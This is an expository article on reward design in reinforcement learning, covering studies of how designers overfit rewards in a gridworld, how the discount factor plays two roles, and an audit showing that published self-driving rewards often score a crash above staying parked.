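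A τ of 0.07 means that a reward that beats another at γ = 0.99 has about a 53% chance of also beating it at γ = 0.8, barely above the 50% expected from random ordering. Even PPO and A2C, the closest pair of algorithms, give the same ordering for only about 62% of reward pairs.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Scores vary from run to run, so even two rankings made in the same context would not match perfectly, and their level of agreement would be the right baseline for the table. In the most extreme example, a reward of −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 (for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither) scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Over 5,000 training runs of 200 steps, the DDQN agent was fed for about 46 steps per run and the A2C agent for almost none. The researchers picked this reward because its gap was among the largest. When they trained 30 more agents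 with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank by almost half, which suggests how much chance had contributed, but it was still large and statistically significant.

The score also depends on how fast the agent learns, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the reward specifies the wrong objective. One reward gives −1 in every state except "neither hungry nor thirsty", which gets 0.1. It averaged about 94,000 at γ = 0.8 and only about 13,000 at γ = 0.99. The likelier explanation for the drop is that the objective is harder to learn at γ = 0.99, since it should not mislead a more far-sighted agent more. Q-learning builds up its estimates gradually from experience, and an agent that never eats has a discounted return of −5 at γ = 0.8 but about −87 at γ = 0.99.

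Simple rewards did well in several contexts. The best reward at γ = 0.99 was −0.05 for both hungry states and 0.5 for both fed states, which is the task metric on a different scale. In follow-up tests with 1,000 agents per reward, it also beat the reward that had seemed best at γ = 0.8 (about 107,000 against 88,000) and roughly matched the one that had seemed best at γ = 0.5. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task metric itself. The simple reward lost clearly at the higher learning rate (about 54,000 against 77,000), but a designer who had kept to it would have avoided most of the problems in this task.

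### What the participants settled on

The 30 participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards each, and only two tried just one. To test for overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained new agents on every reward each participant had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with fixed settings. They counted a final reward as overfit if one of the participant's other rewards beat it by more than 20,000 with at least one of the three algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted by this measure.

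P20, for example, tried a reward of −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100, which scored 1,031. Divided by 100, the submitted reward becomes −0.05, 0.15, 0.05 and 1, which is close to the earlier one. Dividing every reward by the same positive number never changes the best policy, so the two objectives were nearly the same. The lower score probably came from the scale of the numbers, which can greatly affect how well a neural network with a fixed learning rate learns. Participants who relied on the folklore about reward scaling were therefore partly right.

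The 68% figure is less firm than it looks. Booth and colleagues chose the threshold of 20,000, which equals four extra fed steps in each 200-step run. They also compared each participant's final reward with several others under three algorithms, and counted the participant as having overfitted if that reward lost even one comparison. By a stricter measure in their appendix, which compares averages over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted.

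A more basic problem is that the test leaves out the algorithm and settings each participant used. It therefore checks whether an earlier reward did better with other algorithms or settings, but not whether the final reward did better with the participant's own, as the first inequality requires. Someone who chose a worse reward because of one lucky training run would count as having overfitted. The result does show that people who tune by trial and error often discard a reward that would have worked better with another common algorithm. It is less clear how often they do so because they tuned too closely to their own algorithm.

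### Evidence from other tasks

All these experiments used one small gridworld, but studies of other tasks also find that rewards and settings depend on each other. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024), Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues trained agents with PPO to land a simulated spacecraft quickly. They varied one setting and one reward weight at a time, trying 100 values of each, and averaged ten training runs per combination. The best weight for distance from the landing pad depended strongly on the settings, the best weights for velocity depended on them less, and the best weight for tilting hardly changed.

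Dierkes and colleagues also compared tuning the reward weights and the settings separately with tuning them together. For a simulated walking humanoid trained with the SAC algorithm, the default values gave a typical score of 3,273. Tuning only the settings raised it to 4,881, tuning only the weights to 5,284, and tuning both to 6,033. Joint tuning also gave the best typical score on a table-wiping task, but little or no extra benefit on two easier tasks.

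*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports experiments in which agents learned to adjust a search program while it ran, using one of three versions of the reward. Higher discount factors improved results with two versions and worsened them with the third. Someone who had tested only one version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the discount factor for at least one of the others.

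*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* finds a similar problem with methods for improving rewards. The study tested 30 design choices for automated loops, such as how much history to keep, on nine tasks and up to three existing methods. Only four of the choices clearly helped. None of these studies repeats the Hungry Thirsty rankings, so the near-zero correlations still come from only one task. The studies do support the weaker claim that a reward tuned with one learner may not suit another.

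Testing each reward with many learners can limit overfitting. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), a later study that also used Hungry Thirsty, scored each reward with three algorithms, six learning rates, three levels of random exploration and ten random starts, for a total of 540 agents per reward. This is practical in a gridworld, but with a neural-network algorithm that needs three minutes per agent, each edit to the reward would take 27 hours of computing.

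Another precaution is to keep some tasks out of the tuning. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) does this for rewards found by automatic search, comparing them on two training tasks and on a third task not used to choose them.

### Two jobs for the discount factor

Changing γ can change the best policy, as it did for the parcel robot. With the robot's original rewards, the best policy switches at about γ = 0.953, so someone who tries 0.95 and 0.99 to see which trains better is also choosing between the wet route and the dry one.

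Knox gives a simpler case, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two loops of two steps each. The left loop gives a reward of 1 on its first step and 0 on its second, while the right loop gives 0 and then 2. With a discount factor of γ, one round is worth 1 on the left and 2γ on the right, so the right loop is best when γ is above 0.5 and the left loop is best when γ is below 0.5, even though the right loop gives twice as much reward over time.

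A discount factor γ chosen to make learning stable can misrepresent what the designer wants, because γ is part of both the problem and the solver. As part of the problem, it sets how much less a later reward is worth to the designer. As part of the solver, it makes learning more stable by giving less weight to distant rewards, which are hard to predict and add noise to the estimates. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists both uses and a third, representing the chance that the task ends at an unknown time.

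In driving, small changes in the discount factor γ have a large effect on how far into the future rewards influence an agent's choices. Driving agents often act ten times a second, and a reward falls to 10% of its value after ln 0.1 / ln γ steps. Knox calculates that this takes about 2 seconds at γ = 0.9, 23 seconds at 0.99 and just under four minutes at 0.999. At γ = 0.99, anything that happens a minute later has almost no effect on the agent's choices, although most passengers care about more than the next minute of a journey.

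Knox therefore recommends two discount factors, one in the problem and one in the algorithm. For a task that ends, the problem's discount factor should be 1, meaning no discounting. The algorithm can use a lower value if that helps it learn, and the designer then judges the resulting policy by its undiscounted return. Tasks that never end usually need some discounting in the problem as well, to keep the return finite.

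Many researchers already train with one discount factor and evaluate with another without saying so. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that agents for Atari games typically train on discounted rewards, while papers report their undiscounted scores. Castro asks authors to state both discount factors and to use the same evaluation discount factor for every algorithm they compare. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) finds that raising the training discount factor towards 1 is not always enough on its own to remove this mismatch, especially where an agent can return to states it has already visited.

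### Defining the reward twice

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm, which the designer may tune like any other setting. The designer trains the policy on the second version and judges it by the first. This also makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, since each can have its own training reward while all are scored on the same task reward.

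Knox adds that keeping two versions of the reward lets a designer detect some faults by plotting both returns during training. If the return from the training reward keeps rising while the return from the task reward levels off or falls, the agent is collecting the hints without getting better at the task. With only one reward function, the designer needs some other measure of success to make this comparison, and only six of the 24 practitioners plotted the return at all. Keeping two versions also allows each to have its own discount factor.

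Defining the reward twice makes clear which version a designer may edit to make training easier, but it does not ensure that the task reward is correct or help a designer who cannot write one. P25's mistake of ranking the states could also appear in the task reward.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases, both of which follow from this separation. The first is deliberately designing a shaping reward, which is part of the solution, so editing it doesn't change the problem. The second is when watching the agent changes the designer's view of what the task metric should be, provided that the designer edits the reward only to match the new view. For example, if the robot's owner discovers that the dry route runs through a meeting room, the owner may add a penalty for going through it.

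Suppose instead that training is slow at γ = 0.99, and the owner raises the reward for delivery from 10 to 50 only to give the robot a stronger signal and speed up learning. The owner still wants the same thing as before. With a reward of 10, the dry route earns about 4.6 and the wet one 3.9. With 50, the dry route earns about 42.6 and the wet one 43.1, so the robot goes back to crossing the wet floor.

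## Comparing whole drives: rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

Knox and colleagues checked published rewards for self-driving cars without training any agents. They described a few complete drives, added up the reward for each, and asked whether the totals rank the drives as a sensible person would. They compared drives because people find it hard to score a drive consistently but can often say at once which of two is better. The journal version of their paper appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

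### The papers

The audit covers 19 papers. Thirteen come from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and are all the papers on reinforcement learning for driving that the researchers had found there when they began. The other six come from respected venues that specialise in driving. The researchers picked ten of the 19 for close study and describe that choice as arbitrary.

Calculating the total reward for a drive requires the reward formula, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. The last two determine how many rewards a drive collects. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions, so the researchers wrote to the teams behind the other nine. The researchers then dropped one of the ten papers from the tests because collisions seem impossible in its task.

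### A crash against a parked car

The simplest test compares two trajectories. In one, the car drives well halfway to its destination and then crashes. In the other, it stays parked. Knox and colleagues assume that everyone with a stake would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain crash, so a sound reward function should give the parked car the higher return. Below, a reward function "prefers" the drive to which it gives the higher return.

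One of the rewards comes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, introduced the simulator and trained an agent in it with this reward:

$$r=\Delta d-2\,(\Delta s+\Delta o)+0.05\,\Delta v-0.00002\,\Delta c$$

Δ means the change since the previous step, d is progress along the route in metres, v is speed in km/h, and c is collision damage. The quantities s and o are the shares of the car that overlap the sidewalk and the opposite lane. Because every term is a change in one quantity, its total over a drive depends only on that quantity's values at the start and end.

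The audit assumes a 1 km route and a speed of 60 km/h. It sets the crash damage to 1 (total) and assumes that the car ends up entirely in the opposite lane.

| | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Speed | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Damage | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite lane | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Return** | **501** | **0** | **1,003** |

The reward prefers the crash by 501 points. The crash itself costs about 2 points, which the car earns back by driving two metres.

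The damage figure is the least certain of these assumptions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues give no range for it, and CARLA's documentation describes a collision reading that grows with the force of each impact instead of stopping at 1. But a crash that stops a 1,500 kg car travelling at 60 km/h delivers an impulse of about 25,000 kg·m/s, which would subtract 0.5 points. If the simulator measured in centimetres, the crash would subtract 50 points. The parked car would score higher only if the reading exceeded 25 million.

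The next table gives the same comparison for all nine rewards. The figures come from Knox and colleagues, except that the last row corrects a misprint explained below.

| Task | Penalty for a collision | Return if the car crashes halfway | Return if it stays parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | none | 532,980 | 0 |
| Town driving from camera images | 100, plus 1,000 for a second in the wrong lane | 16,900 | 0 |
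| Highway driving | 10 | about 670 | 0 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 |
| Town driving along a computed path | 1 | 599 | 25 |
| Town driving, original CARLA reward | 0.00002 × damage | 501 | 0 |
| Town driving with a motion planner | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 |
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 |
| Driving through a crowd | rises with speed | −2,341.9 | −120 |

Seven of the nine rewards give a crash a higher return than staying parked. The researchers did not calculate returns for the rewards in the nine papers outside the close study, but after examining those rewards they expected a similar proportion to fail.

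Six of the seven failing rewards penalize collisions. The roundabout reward, for example, subtracts 10 points for one. It also gives 5 points for each step at the ideal speed, and at ten steps a second the car has collected 625 points for speed by the halfway mark. A designer who judges the penalty severe because it exceeds the reward for a single step makes the same myopic error as many of the Hungry Thirsty participants. The audit does not establish that designers chose the penalties this way. Some may have kept them low on purpose, so that the agent would keep driving while it learned.

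All seven rewards still give a higher return for arriving than for crashing, so the wrong ranking would not affect the best policy of an agent that could always arrive safely. The ranking matters when the car cannot drive safely, for instance because the road is icy, a sensor has failed or the policy is still poor. The car should then stay parked, but these rewards give it a higher return for setting off.

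### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward function can rank arriving, staying parked and crashing in the right order and still score a policy that crashes far too often above staying parked. In Knox's example, arriving earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −50. A policy that crashes on one drive in ten and arrives on the other nine has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked.

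To measure the risk a reward accepts, the audit uses an idea from utility theory. If a person ranks three outcomes from worst to best, some gamble between the worst and the best should be exactly as attractive to them as the middle one. For a driving reward, the indifference point is the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{arrives})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crashes})$$

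Rearranging gives the number of successful drives that make up for one crash:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{G(\text{parked})-G(\text{crashes})}{G(\text{arrives})-G(\text{parked})}$$

The fraction divides the reward lost in a crash by the reward gained on arrival, both measured relative to staying parked. In Knox's example the ratio is 50 / 10 = 5, so driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked if the car crashes on fewer than one drive in six.

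Drives differ in length, so Knox and colleagues convert this ratio into a distance. Each successful drive covers the full route, of length L, and the drive that ends in a crash covers half of it. At the indifference point, the car therefore travels

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+0.5\right)\times L$$

between collisions. A larger distance means that the reward demands safer driving.

Only the intersection and crowd rewards have an indifference point. Under the other seven, a guaranteed crash scores higher than staying parked, so driving scores higher at any success rate.

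The crowd reward comes from *LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019), which steers a simulated car among pedestrians by searching through possible futures with the help of neural networks. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every time step and another 0.1 for every step on which the car speeds up or slows down. A collision at v metres per second subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5).

The audit takes the route to be 40 m, the width of the maps, with ten steps per second. It uses the average drive that Cai and colleagues measured, which took 29.6 seconds and included 18.2 decelerations. The returns are then:

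- **Arrives:** 296 steps cost 29.6 and the decelerations cost 1.82, for a return of −31.42.
- **Stays parked:** the car waits until the 120-second time limit, and 1,200 steps cost 120.
- **Crashes halfway:** half a drive costs 15.71, and a collision at the average speed of 1.35 m/s costs about 2,326.2, for a return of about −2,341.9.

These returns give

$$p=\frac{-120+2341.9}{-31.42+2341.9}=0.9617$$

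which means about 25 successful drives for each crash, or 1.02 km per collision. (The paper prints the crash return as −515.71, which leaves out the effect of speed. Its own formula gives −2,341.9, and only that value leads to the p it reports.)

Under the intersection reward, a crash scores 9.1 points less than waiting and a successful crossing scores 1.8 more, so about five successful crossings offset one crash. With a 20 m path, the break-even point is one collision per 0.11 km.

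For comparison, the researchers estimated how far American drivers travel between collisions reported to the police. The distance was longest for drivers aged 50 to 60 and shortest for those aged 16 and 17. The researchers also roughly estimated the distance for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by assuming that a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more multiplies the risk by 37. They regard these figures as very loose bounds on the risk that American society accepts, since the law lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving.

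None of the nine rewards requires a policy to drive more safely than a drunk teenager is estimated to drive. Even the strictest, the crowd reward, would allow a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. That ratio implies that the drunk teenager drives about 2,000 km between collisions, and a sober one about 75,000 km.

### How large the penalty would have to be

The same equation also gives the penalty needed for a chosen collision rate. Suppose the CARLA reward should favour driving over staying parked only if the car has at most one collision per 100,000 km, slightly stricter than the estimate for a sober teenager. The car earns about 1 point per metre, or 100 million points over that distance, so the penalty for total damage would have to be about 100 million to cancel them. In the published reward it is 0.00002. Even a threshold set at the drunk teenager's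 collision rate would require about 2 million. These figures are calculated from the published reward and are not results of the audit.

The usual objection to such penalties is that they teach the car not to move. A beginner crashes often, so parking may really score higher than its current policy, and if it learns to park, it never gets the practice it needs to improve. For example, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested a trained agent on their hardest task, in the training town and familiar weather. It drove on average 0.42 km between collisions with fixed objects, 0.58 km between collisions with cars and 17.8 km between collisions with pedestrians. Together, these rates amount to a collision about every 240 m, so the agent earns roughly 240 points from progress per collision. Any penalty much above 240 would make parking score higher than driving.

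Knox and colleagues accept that an agent can get stuck in this way but reject a lenient reward as the solution. A penalty that discourages crashes without stopping the car would have to grow as the car's driving improved, but the reward that defines the task should not change with the learner's skill. They suggest either starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or writing the true reward with the full penalty and adding a separate shaping reward that offsets most of it. The designer gradually removes this shaping reward during training, so by the end the agent is learning from the true reward alone and the shaping no longer affects which policy is best.

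The reply is a sound argument about what the reward should be, but the audit does not test it in training. The researchers leave it to future work to show that agents can learn from rewards that pass their main checks. Neural networks are sensitive to the scale of rewards, and for the CARLA reward the schedule would have to raise the penalty from a few hundred points to 100 million.

Rare crashes also give an agent little to learn from. The CARLA agent trained for 10 million steps, or about 12 days of driving. Even at a constant 60 km/h, that is less than 17,000 km, so a car that met the standard of one collision per 100,000 km would probably finish training without a crash. The agent could not tell from its experience whether it was meeting that standard, even if the reward expressed it correctly.

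A designer who writes a huge penalty should also check that the training software doesn't shrink it. Some programs clip rewards, limiting every value to a fixed range before the agent learns from it. Knox warns about this with an example in which a collision gives a reward of −1,000,000 and reaching the goal gives +1. If the program clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1, the collision penalty becomes only as large as the reward for reaching the goal once.

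### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Knox and colleagues add up rewards without discounting. Nearly all of the papers used discounting in training, but Knox and colleagues treat it as part of the solver. Including it would not fix the CARLA reward. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, the progress rewards, discounted to the start of the drive, are worth about 158 points if the car crashes halfway and about 166 if it arrives. The parked car still gets 0, and crashing is now almost as good as arriving. The crowd reward is unaffected because its designers used a discount factor of 1.

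Route lengths are estimates too. The audit assumes a route of 1 km, but in the CARLA experiments the average distance to the goal ranged from 100 to 770 m, depending on the task and town. A shorter route lowers the returns for crashing and arriving but doesn't change their order. Under the audit's other assumptions, the crash scores higher than staying parked however early it comes, because reaching 60 km/h earns 3 points and ending up in the opposite lane loses only 2. For the crowd reward, a route of 80 m in the same time would imply a higher speed and a larger penalty, and would raise the indifference point from 1 km per collision to 7 km, still far below the drunk teenager's 2,000 km.

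The results are more sensitive to what happens while the car is parked. In the reward for town driving with a motion planner, most of the −3,711 for parking comes from a penalty for driving below the desired speed, which the audit fixes at 60 km/h. But the agent's own actions raise or lower the desired speed. If a parked car kept it below about 21 km/h on average, parking would earn more than the crash. If the desired speed were near zero, parking would earn about 2,290, mainly for keeping a distance from other vehicles, while a successful drive earns about 550. The reward would then be unfaithful because it ranks parking above a successful drive, and the number of rewards that rank a crash above parking would fall from seven to six.

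The crowd reward has a similar weakness. Its 120-second limit stops the simulation, but the system does not treat it as the end of an episode when it learns, so parking returns −120 only because the audit treats the limit as an ending. If the clock kept running, a car parked for 39 minutes would have a lower return than one that crashed. If the audit instead gave a return of 0 to a car that is never sent out, as it does for the highway task, parking would have a higher return than arriving, and no level of safety would justify a drive. A designer who uses this test therefore has to decide what "parked" means before calculating its return, and should try more than one definition.

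Knox and colleagues point out that the racing game does not belong in a comparison with road safety. Under the audit's assumptions, six of the other eight reward functions rank the crash above staying parked.

The comparison with human drivers is also loose. The crowd task consists of short trips among pedestrians at about 5 km/h, and the intersection task consists only of crossings. The human figures cover ordinary driving and count only collisions that the police recorded. A kilometre of crossings is far more dangerous than a kilometre of ordinary road. The ratios of drives to crashes avoid this problem and are still alarming. The intersection reward favours driving over staying parked even if the car crashes on almost one crossing in six.

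An indifference point measures how often a system could crash before staying parked would earn a higher return, and the trained system may crash much less often than that. In about 1,000 simulated test drives, Cai and colleagues' system collided on 0.2%. At 40 m per drive, that is about 20 km per collision, roughly 20 times the distance at its reward's indifference point. Arriving still earns a higher return than crashing, so a capable planner has a reason to avoid crashes even when it already crashes far less often than at the indifference point.

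All nine rewards come from research prototypes published between 2017 and 2020, not from commercial vehicles, so the audit provides no evidence about how companies write theirs. Similar terms remain common in research. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists collision penalties, speed control and distance from the lane centre among the most frequent. A collision penalty is weak evidence of safety until someone adds up the reward the car collects before it crashes.

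## Hints, omissions and double counting in driving rewards

The crash test uses only a reward's totals. Knox and colleagues also examined the rewards term by term, asking whether each term measures something people want from a drive, whether anything important is missing, and whether anything is counted twice.

### Hints that reward worse driving

People want a car to arrive soon and hurt nobody. Hardly anyone cares for its own sake how close it stays to the middle of the lane, but many reward functions for driving give credit for this. Adding such hints about how to drive is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed do it, and think two more arguably do. Each hint describes what a good driver usually does, but in some situations a good driver does something else.

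| Behaviour the reward encourages | Scene in which it makes driving worse |
|---|---|
| Staying near the lane centre | A cyclist is riding along the edge of the lane |
| Not changing lanes | A pedestrian beside the lane is moving unpredictably, and the next lane is free |
| Keeping out of the opposite lane | A broken-down van blocks the road, and nothing is coming |
| Steering straight | The road bends |
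| Overtaking | The car in front has slowed down because of fog |
| Keeping far from other vehicles | The car has to merge into dense traffic |
| Keeping the turn signal off | The car is about to turn |

The lane-change scene comes from Knox and colleagues, and the others are illustrations.

A term for a real cost can also conflict with safety. Penalizing fuel use discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. But if fuel and collisions both have the right weights, a few cents of fuel never outweigh a crash, and any trade between them improves the drive overall. Lane position has no right weight, because an agent can earn more of that reward while the drive gets worse.

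One team's racing-game reward multiplied the car's speed by a factor that shrank as the car moved away from the middle of the track. Racing drivers cut across the track in bends, but the team reported that its trained car "will always try to remain in the track center".

Eight of the ten papers in the close study use shaping. None of the eight separates the hints from the true reward or discusses whether the hints change the best policy. Only two acknowledge using shaping, and only the racing team mentions a drawback. Five of the eight also don't report the return, which makes it hard to tell whether a car crashes often because it learned poorly or because it learned well from a bad reward.

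### Hints that cancel out

There is a way to give hints without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can safely add a reward that depends on the difference between two states. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might estimate how promising the state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

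$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back. Over a trajectory of n steps, the discounted extras add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^{n}\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

When the hints are summed over a run, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the potential is 0 wherever a run can end, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence its starting state, so the hints change every policy's return by the same amount and the best policies stay the same.

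The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate this with a bicycle on a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move along the row has a reward of -1, the final move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. An unsafe hint adds 3 points for every move along the row towards the goal. The safe version gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9, so a move back subtracts an extra 3 points. The returns below follow from these numbers.

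| Behaviour | True reward | With the unsafe bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Goes one step forward and back, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Goes forward and back 100 times, then to the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

The unsafe bonus makes each pointless round trip worth 1 point, so the agent does best by never finishing. With the potential, every return is 9 points above the true one. The slides cite a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for heading towards a goal but did not punish it for heading away. The bicycle rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

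The potential can be any function of the state, including the state's value V\*. Marklund and colleagues showed that mixing V\* itself into the reward can make the worst policy look best. Adding the *difference* in V\* between successive states is harmless, and Klassen notes that it would make learning easy. The difference gives the agent information about its prospects without repeatedly rewarding it for the same prospects.

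The condition about endings needs care in driving because a drive can end in several ways. The progress term in CARLA's original reward is a difference in potential if γ is 1. But the potential is not 0 at the end, so a car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route keeps its 500 points. If progress were only a hint, the car would have to lose its progress points at the end of the drive, whether it crashed or arrived. The true reward would then need a separate term for arriving.

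CARLA's penalty for the opposite lane has the same form. Moving fully into that lane subtracts 2 points, and moving out again restores them. Without discounting, the car can therefore pass a broken-down van with no net penalty, but it can also drive 400 metres on the wrong side before returning. A fixed penalty for each lane change cannot come from a potential, because the car loses twice as many points for changing lanes and changing back as for changing once.

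Potential-based hints preserve the best policy of the original reward, even if that reward doesn't capture what the designer wants. They don't guarantee faster learning either. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for Q-learning these hints have the same effect as adding the potentials to the algorithm's starting value estimates. Badly chosen starting estimates can make an agent take extremely long to find a goal for the first time. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that robotics researchers have mostly kept to ordinary shaping rather than the potential-based kind.

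### Outcomes left out or counted twice

A reward that leaves out an outcome gives that outcome no weight. Knox and colleagues list eight outcomes that a driving reward should cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside. They judge that all ten rewards they studied closely lack at least one of these, though they call this judgement highly subjective. The rewards include time, collisions and progress most often.

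Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found the same gaps in a later review of driving rewards, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. They cited nine papers that leave out comfort, and they found that the rewards they examined consistently ignored fuel efficiency and other costs.

Some rewards even leave out progress. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes one that penalizes only collisions and leaving the road. If other vehicles react to the car, its best policy under this reward is never to move. The car still learned to drive because it also trained by imitating human drivers, and because the simulated traffic replayed recorded journeys and would hit a stationary car. In *DriveMind* (2025), an agent trained with only a collision penalty ended up at near-zero speed.

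The opposite fault is counting one outcome in two terms. For example, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the car. Both penalties are needed, because only the collision penalty covers injured people and only the repair penalty covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other objects and repairs to the car, then removing the repair part from it.

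Double counting also makes a reward harder to understand. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses one term for the distance covered in each step and another for speed, as a share of 80 km/h. The speed term rewards distance a second time, although it seems to reward fast driving. Over the same distance, a car that drives at half the speed collects half as much per step for twice as many steps. With ten steps a second and no discounting, the speed terms for a 1 km drive add up to 450 times their weight at any constant speed. Only discounting or a time limit gives the agent a reason to drive faster.

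### Loopholes found after training

Other faults appear only when somebody watches a trained agent. To check whether the reward is responsible for an odd behaviour, Knox and colleagues suggest changing the trajectory just enough to remove that behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original earns more, the reward probably has a loophole.

Jaeger and colleagues found a flaw in the reward of Roach, a popular driving agent for CARLA. The reward compares the car's speed with a desired speed set by hand-written rules. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a car that stands still gets the full speed reward. Lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some agents learned to stay put through the green and wait for the next red. Most agents eventually stopped doing this, but they still approached green lights unusually slowly.

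In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) describe several failures they encountered while tuning a reward for highway driving. A large reward for speed made the car accelerate until it crashed, so they lowered that reward. Later the car switched endlessly between two or three lanes, so they added 0.3 points for every step in the rightmost lane.

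The second problem looks like a missing outcome, since neither the speed reward nor the collision penalty discouraged needless lane changes. A small penalty for passenger discomfort would have addressed the cause. The bonus instead rewards the car for staying in a particular lane, even when another vehicle needs room to merge. The final reward still has the fault that the crash test exposes. A collision subtracts 1 point and each step at high speed adds 0.5, so three fast steps followed by a crash score higher than never setting off.

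Measuring several things at once can reveal a loophole. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an early version of a traffic simulator seemed to respond strongly to its speed reward. Further measurements, including the share of vehicles that barely moved, showed that most of the vehicles it controlled had stalled. Abouelazm and colleagues doubt that anyone can search for loopholes by hand in a task as complex as driving. They suggest starting from programs that generate dangerous traffic scenes automatically.

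### Settings missing from the paper

Nine of the ten closely studied papers left out some of the details needed to rebuild their tasks, and such details can change the objective. In one urban-driving paper, the system calculates a reward every 0.1 seconds, but the agent chooses an action every 0.4 seconds and receives the sum of four rewards. Someone who rebuilt the task and calculated the reward once per action would cut the speed reward to a quarter but leave the 10-point collision penalty unchanged. The discount factor of 0.99 applies once per action, so a reward falls to a tenth of its value after about 92 seconds, rather than the 23 seconds it would take if the discount applied every 0.1 seconds.

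Sometimes even the researchers could not supply the missing detail. The CARLA paper's first author could only say that γ was probably 0.99, and a highway paper's first author did not know how many seconds one simulator frame represented. Knox and colleagues suspect that papers with incomplete descriptions also tend to have worse rewards, but they did not test this. They recommend writing out the full problem, partly because doing so may help the designer notice mistakes.

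### What counts as progress

Replacing hints with outcomes is harder than it sounds, as Knox and colleagues found when they tried to define progress to the destination. Their first candidate was the share of the route covered in each step:

$$\frac{\text{distance left at step } t-1\;-\;\text{distance left at step } t}{\text{length of the whole route}}$$

These shares add up to 1 over a complete trip. (The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would give −1.)

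Because every metre counts the same, a taxi service that always dropped its passengers off exactly halfway would score 0.5 on average, the same as one that completed half of its trips and cancelled the rest before setting off. But Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second for their own commutes, since a passenger whose ride never came is still at home.

Adding a bonus for arriving would break the tie in favour of the second service. But it would not reflect how bad each stopping place is, which depends on what the passenger wants to do there. Knox and colleagues suspect that the worst places are usually those far from both the start and the destination, so the value of a trip should fall and then rise as its stopping place gets closer to the destination. The loss also depends on the purpose of the trip, since a passenger who needs urgent medicine from a drugstore loses more by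 stopping short than one who wants a snack.

Other outcomes raise similar problems. The penalties for breaking traffic laws include fines, lost time and sometimes prison, but they leave out the harm to everyone else. Passengers could rate each ride, but surveys are a nuisance and people report their own experience unreliably. Whether they use the service again may be better evidence.

### Putting a price on everything

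Even well-defined outcomes come in different units, so a designer has to choose weights before adding them up. Knox and colleagues propose measuring every outcome in money instead, which removes the need for weights. The reward for a drive would be the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone the drive affects.

Some of the prices already exist. Government agencies use a "value of statistical life" to decide how much to spend on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1 to a passenger, CARLA's original reward, which gives 1,000 points per kilometre, would need a penalty of 11.6 billion points for a death.

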